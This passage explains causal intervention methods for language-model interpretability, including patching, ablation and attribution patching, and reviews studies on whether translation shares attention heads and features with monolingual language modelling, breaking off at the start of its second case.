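# Causal interventions for finding components shared between translation and monolingual language modelling

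## How interventions test whether a component serves two tasks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train such models mainly on documents written in a single language, yet the models can translate between languages. Researchers disagree about whether a model that turns a German sentence into English relies on the same internal parts that let it continue any German or English text, or also has parts that matter for little besides translation. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) defend the first view in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, while Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) report small groups of parts that specialise in aspects of translating in *Translation Heads*. Both may be right about different steps in translation, since setting the output language and conveying the meaning of a sentence need not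 depend on the same parts.

Researchers can't tell from performance alone whether translation and monolingual language modelling share components, because a model with good German and good English will probably translate well between them either way. So they intervene on one component, changing its output while the model runs and leaving the rest alone, and measure the effect on a translation and on a task in one language.

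### The parts of a language model

The models at issue are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama and Gemma. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write what happens to token *i* at layer *l* as

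$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the token's vector, *a* is what the attention part of the layer contributes, and *m* is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron) contributes. Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the earlier sum in place. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is the reason why interventions on single parts are practical: a researcher can take one term out of the sum, or swap it for another, and let the later layers compute on the result.

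Attention moves information between tokens. Every layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes how much weight to give to that token and to every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's vector. In a decoder-only model, a token can't draw on later tokens. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers; the largest GPT-2 has 1,200. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. A *component* is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a sparse feature. A sparse feature is a direction in the vectors that a separately trained network has isolated because the direction is active on few texts.

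After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of that probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens: −2 corresponds to about 13.5%, −5 to about 0.7% and −8 to about 0.03%. Log-probabilities have the convenience that they add up. The log-probability of a whole reference translation *r* after a prompt *p* is the sum over its tokens,

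$$\log \pi(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

To compute it, researchers feed the model the reference translation one token at a time, regardless of what the model would have produced on its own, and record the log-probability of each correct next token. This method, called teacher forcing, lets them compare two versions of a model on the same words.

### One model, two tasks

A model uses the same weights to translate as to work in one language, and only the prompt differs. To make a model translate, researchers mostly use a few-shot prompt, which contains some finished translations followed by a sentence to translate. Brinton and colleagues give two finished pairs and label every line with the name of its language, so the prompt ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Lasnier and colleagues usually give five pairs and label the lines only as questions and answers.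 Their prompt has no instruction or language names, so only the examples indicate the task.

The usual score for the output is BLEU, which measures how closely the short word sequences in the model's translation match those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The references come from FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. Its FLORES-200 version covers over 200 languages, with 997 sentences for development and 1,012 for testing. BLEU is known to give good translations low scores when their wording differs from the reference, and Brinton and colleagues concede that it may represent translation quality poorly. Lasnier and colleagues add MetricX-24, a neural network that rates translations from 0 to 25, with higher scores for more errors. Its ratings correlate highly with human judgments.

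Two tests recur for work in a single language. One is MultiBLiMP, which consists of minimal pairs, or pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Many models have near-perfect accuracy in many languages, so Brinton and colleagues also compute a margin, the average difference between the two log-probabilities. The margin can shrink long before the model starts getting pairs wrong, so it is more sensitive to the effects of an intervention.

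GlobalMMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in many languages. Its score can again be plain accuracy or a margin. To compute the margin, Brinton and colleagues pick a wrong option at random and subtract its log-probability from that of the right answer. If an intervention lowers this margin, the model separates right from wrong answers less well.

Neither test measures language modelling in the strict sense, which is the prediction of ordinary running text. One test isolates grammar, while the other requires knowledge of the world, which a model needs a language to express but which is distinct from command of that language. A head may therefore matter for one test and not the other, so the term "monolingual task" covers more than one ability.

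### Three meanings of "shared"

When researchers call a component shared between translation and a monolingual task, they may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the component *affects* both tasks, so changing its output changes the results of both. A stronger claim is that both tasks *depend on* it, so the model does worse at each without it. The strongest is that the component *does the same computation* in both.

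A head can influence a task without being necessary for it, for example when another head can supply the same information. A head that both tasks need may also do different things in each. Suppose a head brings information from an earlier noun to the current token. In translation, that noun might be the source word that the model must now render in the target language. In a grammar test, it might be the subject, whose number determines the verb form. Researchers could reasonably describe this as one operation, "fetch the relevant noun", or as two.

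Most experiments aim at the two weaker claims. Brinton and colleagues say they want to find only whether the same heads influence the model's behaviour in several tasks, not the exact function of each head. A component can then be defined as shared if its causal effect on both translation and a monolingual task exceeds that of a suitable control, such as an intervention on randomly chosen heads. This does not establish that the component does the same computation in both tasks. A component is task-specific if removing it harms one task and harms the others no more than the control does.

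### Activation patching

Activation patching is the main tool for finding components that matter. A component's activation is its output on a particular input, and patching replaces that output with the one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for two prompts that differ in only one respect.

In an invented example, the clean prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is asleep". The counterfactual prompt is identical except that "horse" replaces "dog". For both prompts, the researcher supplies the first French word, "Le", and measures the log-probability of "chien", the French for dog.

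1. The model runs on the clean prompt. The researcher saves the activations of all heads and notes the log-probability of "chien", which should be fairly high.
2. The model runs on the counterfactual prompt. The log-probability of "chien" is now low, because the source sentence mentions no dog.
3. The model runs on the counterfactual prompt again, but at one head and one token position the researcher overwrites the activation with the value from the clean run. All later layers compute on the altered sum.

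If "chien" becomes more likely in the third run, that head's output carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the last step for every other head.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction *denoising*. It puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the correct answer. The opposite direction, *noising*, puts an activation from the counterfactual run into the clean run to test whether the model still gives the correct answer. If it does not, the original activation was necessary for that answer.

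Restoring a component and spoiling it can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example. Suppose that a late component C produces the right answer only if two earlier components, A and B, both supply correct input. Restoring A alone does not recover the answer, because B is still wrong, but spoiling A alone ruins it. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A alone recovers the answer, and spoiling A alone does no harm because B still supplies correct input. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these arrangements. In a test for shared components, a head may likewise be sufficient to produce a correct translation without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient.

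Restoring a head in layer 20 may also restore information that the first 19 layers computed from the clean prompt, because the head's saved activation depends on their output. A successful patch at layer 20 therefore does not show that the earlier components are unimportant.

Both teams adapt the procedure to whole sentences. Lasnier and colleagues patch in the restoring direction, but they insert the head's average activation over many clean prompts instead of its value on one. They score a single token of the reference translation, at the position where the predictions from the two prompts differ most. Brinton and colleagues use the same reference translation after two source sentences, one matching and one mismatched. They patch at the last token of the prompt, just before the translation begins, and sum the log-probabilities over the entire translation.

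### The indirect effect

The size of a patching result has a standard name, the indirect effect. Let *m*(*x*) be the output measure on prompt *x*, here the log-probability of the correct word, and let *z* be a component. For a patch in the restoring direction,

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = m(x_{\text{cf}};\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{cf}})$$

The two terms in the component's effect use the same input and differ only in the component's state. The total effect is the gap in $m$ between the two prompts, $\mathrm{TE} = m(x_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{cf}})$. Dividing the component's effect by the total effect gives the share of the gap that the component closes.

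In the invented case, suppose the log-probability of "chien" is −2 on the clean prompt and −8 on the counterfactual prompt, so the total effect is 6. If patching one head into the counterfactual run raises the log-probability to −5, the indirect effect is 3, which is half the total effect.

However, "half" depends on the unit. The probability of "chien" is 13.5% on the clean prompt, 0.03% on the counterfactual prompt and 0.7% in the patched run, so by this measure the same head recovers less than 5% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on probabilities for this reason. Components add to the scores from which the model computes probabilities, and the same addition can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Log-probabilities track these additions more closely, though they flatten out once the correct word is already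 the most likely. They also do not distinguish a head that raises "chien" specifically from one that raises animal names in general, including "cheval", the French for horse. The difference between the two words' log-probabilities does distinguish them, but it can also grow because the patch has damaged the model and made "cheval" less likely.

Suppose the researcher now patches the same head in the other direction, and the log-probability of "chien" on the clean prompt falls only from −2 to −3. Restoring this head alone recovers half the gap, but corrupting it alone loses only a sixth, presumably because some other component provides the same information. The researcher also cannot add up the indirect effects of several heads. Two heads that each recover half the gap may together recover all of it, or hardly more than either does alone if they supply the same information.

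Every run so far was a translation run, and the two prompts differed only in the animal, so the result shows only that the head carries information about the animal when the model translates. The head could be equally active when the model continues a French story about a dog, or it could contribute nothing there. To find out, the researcher needs a second experiment with monolingual prompts and a measure that fits them.

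Exact patching needs a separate run for every head, which takes a lot of compute when there are many heads and examples. Brinton and colleagues therefore use attribution patching, which estimates the indirect effects of all heads at once from gradients.

### Where the method comes from

The indirect effect comes from medical and social statistics. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalised the split into direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl relabelled them "natural" effects in 2001. *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl's 2001 paper (online edition 2013), discusses a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. To isolate the indirect effect through aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under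 treatment. This is rarely possible with people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but it is easy with a neural network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22% and "he" about 3%; with "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to about 32%. They kept "nurse" in the prompt, set individual components to the values they took under "man", and measured how far the balance between the pronouns moved. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Meng and colleagues applied the method to factual recall, using prompts about facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Instead of using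 a second prompt, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name and then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a changed head influence everything that comes after it. Path patching restricts the change to one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the model's final output. In the procedure described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher runs the model on the original prompt with the sender's activation from the other prompt, holds the remaining heads at their original values, and saves what the receiver computes. A final run on the original prompt replaces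 only the receiver's value with the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this separates two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching: head A may act on the output only through head B, or it may act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the result. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the technique as a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. However, *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, notes that path patching on its own identifies only which heads are important. Further work is needed to determine what those heads compute and to establish the strongest of the three claims about sharing.

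### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and test what the model can no longer do. Something has to replace that contribution, and ablation methods differ in what they use.

| Intervention | Prompt during the run | What replaces the activation | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring patch (denoising) | Counterfactual | Its value on the clean prompt | Return of the correct answer |
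| Spoiling patch, or resample ablation (noising) | Clean | Its value on another prompt | Loss of the correct answer |
| Mean ablation | Clean | Its average over many prompts | Loss of performance |
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros | Loss of performance |

Zero ablation is the simplest form of ablation, but zero has no special meaning in the model, and later layers may never have received it from that head in training. Mean ablation keeps the head's typical output and removes only what varies between prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled. Resample ablation inserts a value the head produces on another input. It is the same operation as patching in the spoiling direction, but the name emphasizes the removal.

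Lasnier and colleagues set the outputs of their attention heads to zero and compare the damage with that from doing the same to an equal share of randomly chosen heads, redrawn for each generation. Brinton and colleagues replace each head's output with its average over the translation prompts, at every token position, and use the same number of random heads from the same layers as a control. Both studies need these random controls because removing any set of heads may make a model worse.

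Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Patching isolates the one respect in which two prompts differ, whereas ablating a head has an effect if the head matters for anything in the prompt, such as the language, the topic or the form of the question. For a study of sharing, however, ablation has the practical advantage that it needs no second prompt. The researcher can remove the same head in the same way while the model translates, scores minimal pairs or answers questions, and then compare the losses. Patching a monolingual task requires a new pair of prompts, and the resulting indirect effect concerns a different contrast from the one in the translation experiment.

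In the invented case, the researcher might set the head to zero while the model scores French minimal pairs. Suppose the average margin falls from 3.0 to 2.4, while removing random heads from the same layer lowers it only to 2.9. Together with the earlier patching result, this supports the claims that the head affects both tasks and that performance on the grammar test depends partly on it. The evidence that translation depends on the head is weaker, since spoiling the head lowered the score for "chien" by only a sixth of the gap. To test this, the researcher would also have to ablate the head during translation and compare BLEU with the same kind of control. The head might still pass on the identity of an animal in one task and the number of a subject in the other.

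## The case that translation reuses general language-modelling components

In machine translation, an *interlingua* is a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. A system that uses one converts the source sentence into the interlingua and then produces the target sentence from it. A system that handled each source-target pair separately would need 56 mechanisms to translate among eight languages, while a system with an interlingua needs only 16, one to read and one to write each language.

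Brinton and colleagues propose that large language models have come to work this way without anyone designing them to. Under their interlingua hypothesis, a model maps the source sentence into a latent feature space, a set of internal directions that stand for grammatical and semantic properties, and generates the target sentence from that space. The space isn't specific to translation, so when the model translates from German, it builds the same features from the German words as it would to continue a German text. When it writes French, it turns features into French words in the same way whether they came from French or English text. Translation would then consist largely of reused monolingual machinery, with no need for components specific to a language pair.

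Earlier translation systems give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. Engineers trained those networks mainly on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) and usually had to impose an interlingua, a representation shared across languages, through the design or the training objective, which somewhat reduced quality. In the studies that Brinton and colleagues review, networks that shared everything between languages did worse than networks with at least some language-specific parts. Today's models are larger and train mostly on unpaired text, so this result may not apply to them. The hypothesis also concerns only the finished model, so it could be true even if the shared features need some parallel text in the training data to form.

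If translation reuses general language-modelling components, a model's BLEU score for a language pair should be predictable from its ability in each language separately. Some components should also affect both translation and monolingual tasks. Finally, further training on monolingual text in a language the model has seen little of should improve translation from that language nearly as much as training on translated sentence pairs. Interventions test the second prediction, while evidence for the other two supports reuse indirectly.

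### Shared features in the middle layers

The idea that a model first reads and then writes comes from work on language models in general. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped whole layers and concluded that models process text in four stages. The first, detokenization, joins fragments into larger units. The second builds features that depend on the context. During this stage the model makes little progress towards predicting the next token, although classifiers can extract more and more information from its vectors. The third stage converts the features into plausible next tokens, and the fourth removes obsolete features that only add noise. Brinton and colleagues simplify this to two halves, in which the first half of the layers composes abstract representations of the input and the second half uses them to choose the next token. If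 the features at the midpoint are the same in every language, the second half could start from the features of a German sentence and write English.

There is some evidence that translation and monolingual language modelling share many components. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that inputs with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in the intermediate layers. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) intervened on individual features in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. Two of that team later co-wrote the paper on the interlingua hypothesis, which takes these findings as its premise.

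They studied Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built to support 23 languages. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that isolates sparse features, on the middle layer's vectors. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that detect grammatical concepts such as gender, number or tense from those vectors, with one probe per concept per language. They then estimated how strongly each feature influenced each probe and kept the 32 most influential features for each probe. For a given concept, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

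To test whether the probes depended on the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. Average probe accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64%.

The translation experiment instead forced a feature up or down. While the model translated, the researchers fixed a single feature at a multiple of its highest natural value, at the last token of each generation step. Changing the tense feature, for instance, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. They tested tense, number and gender in English, French and German, and tense and number in Turkish, with 64 examples per setting. Changing one feature was often enough to flip the intended property of the translation and rarely affected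 the others, though for some concepts one feature was often not enough. The researchers had to tune the values for each concept and language, typically to levels outside the natural range, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

Brinkmann and colleagues summarise this as evidence that intervening on grammatical features predictably changes the model's behaviour in both monolingual and translation settings. The evidence for translation comes from text that the model generated. The monolingual evidence is weaker because it comes from changes in the accuracy of classifiers reading the middle layer, which can detect a concept there even if the model doesn't use it when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues found some features that strongly affected the classifiers but had no comparable effect on generation. Their work makes it plausible that German and French share grammatical features in the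 model, but gives less reason to think that the model uses those features in the same way when translating and when continuing a text.

### Generative causal mediation

To find the heads that matter for translation, Brinton and colleagues adapted generative causal mediation. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method for behaviours that spread over a long response, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or answering in verse. The method scores whole responses because no single token shows such a behaviour, and the same is true of a translation. The original method contrasts two responses, for example one in verse and one in prose, whereas the translation version uses only the correct translation and changes the sentence that the model reads before it.

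Suppose the reference translation *r* is "Le chien dort", for the source sentence "The dog is asleep".

1. The researcher writes the usual two-example prompt, which ends in a colon, with "The dog is asleep" as its last source sentence. This is the original prompt, $p_{\text{orig}}$.
2. The counterfactual prompt, $p_{\text{cf}}$, is identical except for its last source sentence, which is now something unrelated, say "The train was late".
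3. The model runs on both prompts, and the researcher uses teacher forcing to compute the log-probability of "Le chien dort" after each.
4. In both runs the researcher saves every head's activation at the final colon.
5. The researcher replaces one head's activation from the original run with its activation from the counterfactual run and measures the score again.

The score is a preference for the correct translation,

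$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

Either term alone would be hard to interpret, because the log-probability of a translation depends on its length, how common its words are and how well the model writes French, regardless of the source. Subtracting one term from the other removes most of these effects. Without any patch, *M* is the total effect of swapping the source. For example, if "Le chien dort" has a log-probability of −6 after the matching source and −21 after the mismatched one, *M* is 15.

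The indirect effect of a head *z* is the part of this preference that changes with the head's state,

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = M(z_{\text{orig}}) - M(z_{\text{cf}})$$

Here $z_{\text{orig}}$ and $z_{\text{cf}}$ are the head's activations at the colon under the two prompts. If the patch goes only into the run on the original prompt, the second term of *M* stays the same and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}};\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{cf}})$$

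This is a spoiling patch. If the log-probability of "Le chien dort" falls from −6 to −7, the head's indirect effect is 1, and the patch makes the translation about 2.7 times less likely. A negative effect means that the unpatched head makes the correct translation less likely.

The final colon is a convenient place to patch because both prompts have one. The two source sentences usually differ in length and wording, so there is no obvious way to match their tokens. A head at the colon can also attend to the entire source sentence. The model predicts the first token of the translation from this position. When it scores later tokens, it can attend to the heads' output at the colon and to the source sentence itself, which the patch does not change.

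Brinton and colleagues applied the procedure to Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used 100 examples for each of the 56 directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

### Estimating every head at once

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so exact patching on 5,600 examples would require more than 5.7 million runs, one for each head and example. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, warn that the cost can become prohibitive for the largest models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much cheaper estimate, and Brinton and colleagues use it. Written out, the estimate is a sum:

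$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(z) = \sum_k \left(z_k^{\text{orig}} - z_k^{\text{cf}}\right) \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_k}$$

A head's activation is a list of numbers, and $z_k$ is the *k*-th. The derivative $\partial M / \partial z_k$ is the rate at which *M* would change if $z_k$ moved slightly from its value in the original run, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives. We can estimate how much replacing the whole activation would change *M* by multiplying each derivative by the change in its $z_k$ and adding up the products.

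A head's activation might, for example, have only two numbers, (0.5, 2.0) after the matching source and (0.1, −1.0) after the mismatched one. The differences are 0.4 and 3.0. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), the estimated indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.32. The second number contributes nearly all of it, mostly because it changed so much between the two prompts. Even a number to which *M* is very sensitive contributes nothing if it has the same value in both prompts.

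The saving is possible because one backward pass yields the gradient for every head, and two forward passes yield all the activations. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the same count for the connections between components. The 5,600 translation examples therefore need 16,800 passes instead of 5.7 million.

However, the method assumes that the slope at $z_{\text{orig}}$ stays constant up to $z_{\text{cf}}$, so it can miss components that exact patching would find. Brinkmann and colleagues reduced this risk in their work on grammatical features by taking the slope at ten points between the two values, which takes more computation. The translation study uses only the slope at $z_{\text{orig}}$, so the effects in the next paragraphs are estimates.

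### Four prompt conditions

A head can have a large effect on *M* without helping to translate. It might respond to any change in the source, or carry words forward for the model to repeat. Brinton and colleagues therefore estimated the effects under four conditions. The last column of the table gives the results for head 18 in layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B (head 13.18), the strongest they found. The figures are average absolute effects.

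| Condition | Languages of source and reference | Does either source sentence match the reference? | Effect of head 13.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Different | Yes, one does | 1.076 |
| Null cross-language | Different | No | 0.204 |
| Same-language | Same | Yes, word for word | 0.137 |
| Null same-language | Same | No | 0.045 |

In the null cross-language condition, the model might read one of two German sentences before an English reference that translates neither. Swapping the German sentences still changes the source, and the reference is still good English. A head that merely responded to a new source sentence, or promoted fluent English in general, should therefore have about the same effect here as in translation. Head 13.18 has about a fifth of its translation effect. The other four-fifths, a difference of 0.87, appear only when the reference translates one of the two German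 sentences.

The same-language condition tests for copying. The "translation" of an English sentence is the same English sentence, so a head that passes on source words for repetition should have a large effect. This test matters because names and numbers often stay the same in translation, and a copying head could raise the score of a correct translation without helping to translate the other words. The null same-language condition shows how much of the effect in the copying task comes from the swap alone. For head 13.18, the swap accounts for 0.045 of the 0.137 effect, so the match between source and reference adds 0.09 when the model copies, compared with 0.87 when it translates.

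The pattern holds beyond this head. Over all heads in Llama, the average effect in translation is 3.0 times that in the null cross-language condition, and over the top ten it is 5.2 times. In Aya the ratios are 2.5 and 4.3. The top-ten ratios are somewhat inflated because the paper's appendix ranks heads by the difference between these same two conditions. This selection doesn't affect the ratios over all heads. Brinton and colleagues also estimated the effects of sparse features and found the same pattern, but with a weaker separation between conditions. A few of the top-ranked features had their main effect in the same-language conditions.

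These controls establish that the heads matter for matching a translation to its source, and that neither fluency in the target language nor word-for-word copying explains their effect. They don't establish that the heads are shared, and on their own they might suggest the opposite. The researchers call the heads "translation-specific" at this stage, and the low score in the copying condition means that one simple task in a single language hardly uses them. A defender of the interlingua hypothesis can reply that copying needs no meaning. The model can repeat a sentence token by token, so a head that carries abstract content would add little. That is plausible, but none of the four conditions involves a monolingual task that depends on meaning or grammar, so they can't distinguish such a head from one that serves translation alone. The case for sharing depends on a separate step, in which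 the researchers ablated ten of the strongest heads for each target language and found that GlobalMMLU scores fell as well as BLEU.

### Where the heads lie and how stable they are

All of Llama's top ten heads are in layers 13 and 14, while Aya's are spread over layers 15 to 20. Brinton and colleagues associate these heads with the layers that refine concepts into increasingly abstract representations, as the four-stage account would suggest. This fits Llama well, because its heads are just before the midpoint, where the source sentence should already exist as abstract features that a head can bring to the colon. It fits Aya less well. Brinkmann and colleagues treat layer 16 as the middle of the 8-billion-parameter Aya model, and nine of its top ten heads are in that layer or later, in the half that the hypothesis assigns to writing.

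A few heads account for most of the effect. Across the 56 directions, the strongest head in Llama had between 60 and 162 times the effect of the median head. The ratio was largest for translation into Spanish, German and French, and smallest for translation into Hindi and Hebrew. In Aya, the ratio ranged from 51 to 104.

These heads are also nearly the same in every direction. Nine of Llama's top ten rank among the 30 most influential heads in all 56 directions, and the tenth does in 55. The signs of their effects are also stable, so a head that favours the correct translation from Turkish into French almost always favours it from English into Arabic. Hebrew and Hindi depart most from the common pattern. Effect sizes are harder to compare because the model starts from a different probability for the reference translation in each direction.

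This is good evidence that the model did not learn each pair of languages separately. If it had, the leading heads for German to English should differ from those for Hindi to Spanish. The evidence is less decisive for the interlingua hypothesis, because under that hypothesis the mechanism is independent of the task as well as the language. A mechanism used for every language, but only for translation, would produce the same 56 lists of heads.

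### Predicting translation from monolingual scores

The other two predictions involve no intervention on components. For the first, Brinton and colleagues tried to predict the BLEU score $t_{ST}$ for each pair of source language *S* and target language *T* from the model's monolingual scores $l_S$ and $l_T$. They fitted two equations,

$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T$$

$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T + \beta_{ST}(l_S \cdot l_T)$$

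The second equation adds a term for the language pair. They argue that if translation depended on mechanisms for particular pairs, this term should improve the prediction. They measure this by R², the share of the variation in BLEU that the equation accounts for. The table gives R² for 18 languages, without and then with the pair term.

| Monolingual measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
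| GlobalMMLU accuracy | 0.739 / 0.741 | 0.510 / 0.510 |
| MultiBLiMP margin | 0.324 / 0.324 | 0.233 / 0.234 |
| MultiBLiMP accuracy | 0.294 / 0.294 | 0.235 / 0.236 |
| Perplexity per token | 0.046 / 0.046 | 0.002 / 0.003 |

The pair term adds almost nothing in any row, but because it multiplies the two scores, it can detect only whether ability in the source language counts for more when ability in the target language is also high. It would not show a special affinity between two related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Another analysis limits how large such effects could be. It gives each of 24 languages one score as a source and one as a target, both computed from BLEU itself, and these scores account for 93% of the variation in Llama and 88% in Aya. The remaining 7% and 12% include all effects of particular pairs, as well as noise.

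The choice of monolingual measure matters far more than the pair term. GlobalMMLU, which tests general knowledge and is the measure furthest from language modelling, predicts translation best. Perplexity comes closest to language modelling in the strict sense, since it measures how well the model predicts running text, but it predicts almost none of translation performance. This may be because perplexity per token is a poor basis for comparing languages, as a tokenizer may cut the same sentence into many more pieces in one language than in another.

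Brinton and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The amount of training text is the obvious alternative explanation. A model that has seen more Polish will probably answer questions in Polish better and translate Polish better, even if it uses separate components for the two tasks. Brinton and colleagues also found that average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya. This may be because writing a language is harder for these models than understanding it, or because BLEU penalizes awkward wording more than misreading.

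### Fine-tuning on Xhosa

To test the last prediction, the researchers took models that handle Xhosa poorly and trained them further on about 100 million tokens. One version of each model was trained on monolingual text, 80% in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German to prevent forgetting. The other was trained on parallel data, which paired Xhosa and English sentences in both directions. The test prompts for both versions included a few example translations, but the first version's extra training data included none. The table's last column divides the gain from monolingual text by the gain from parallel data.

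| Direction | Model | BLEU before | After monolingual text | After parallel data | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| English to Xhosa | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya-3B | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

The first row is the strongest result for the hypothesis outside the experiments on heads. Llama already writes English well, so it lacked only the ability to read Xhosa, which it could learn from Xhosa text without translations. The same model gained much less when translating from English into Xhosa. If writing Xhosa were also a purely monolingual skill, monolingual text should have helped there about as much as parallel data did. Brinton and colleagues note that parallel data can both improve a model's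 command of the language and strengthen translation-specific mechanisms, which would explain the gap.

The scores for translation into Xhosa are weak evidence either way, though, because they are inconsistent and none is above 4.25, a level at which the output is hardly usable. TinyAya did slightly better with monolingual text than with parallel data when translating from English, French and German, but Llama did so only from German.

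Only the monolingual version also got extra English, French and German text, which may explain why it retained those languages better, rather than the absence of translations. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama with German and Thai, which it already handled well, neither kind of training consistently improved results. Training on parallel data lowered the English-to-Thai BLEU score from 15.21 to 10.31.

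### The limits the authors set

Brinton and colleagues expect models to translate through a mixture of mechanisms, some specific to translation, rather than through the interlingua alone. They cite *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) for components selective for translating single words. Todd, Li and colleagues found a small set of attention heads with a strong causal influence on many tasks demonstrated by examples in the prompt. They proposed that these heads carry the identity of the task, and summed the heads' average outputs to obtain a vector for each task. A model could combine this task signal with shared features for meaning, so evidence for one is compatible with the other.

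The experiments cover two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. Larger models, or models trained to reason at length before they answer, may divide translation and monolingual language modelling among their components differently. The experiments also cover few language pairs, and only the Xhosa experiment involves a language that the models had little ability in.

Finally, the patches affect only the last token of the prompt, so they miss whatever the model computes at earlier positions. This is a considerable omission because the model processes much of the source sentence at that sentence's own tokens. For the hypothesis to hold, the model must turn German words into abstract features there in the same way as it does for any German text. A patch at the final colon detects the features that a head brings forward from those tokens, but it does not show which heads built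 them or whether the same heads do so when there is nothing to translate.

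## The case that a small set of heads is specialised for translation

When a model continues a French text, the text shows which language comes next, and many continuations are acceptable. When it translates, the output must be in a different language from the source sentence and have the same meaning. Lasnier and colleagues argue that each of these two requirements depends on a small group of attention heads. *Language heads* carry information about which language the output should be in, and *equivalence heads* carry the requirement that the output mean the same as the source. The paper calls equivalence heads "translation heads", although a model needs both kinds to translate.

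Several findings suggest that a small set of heads is specialised for translation. Few heads stand out, the two groups barely overlap, and both recur across language pairs. Adding the heads' typical output makes a model translate without any instruction, and removing the heads breaks translation in ways that match their supposed roles. Lasnier and colleagues tested eleven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Their most detailed results come from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and cover 20 translation directions, to and from English for ten languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Wolof.

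### Two counterfactual prompts

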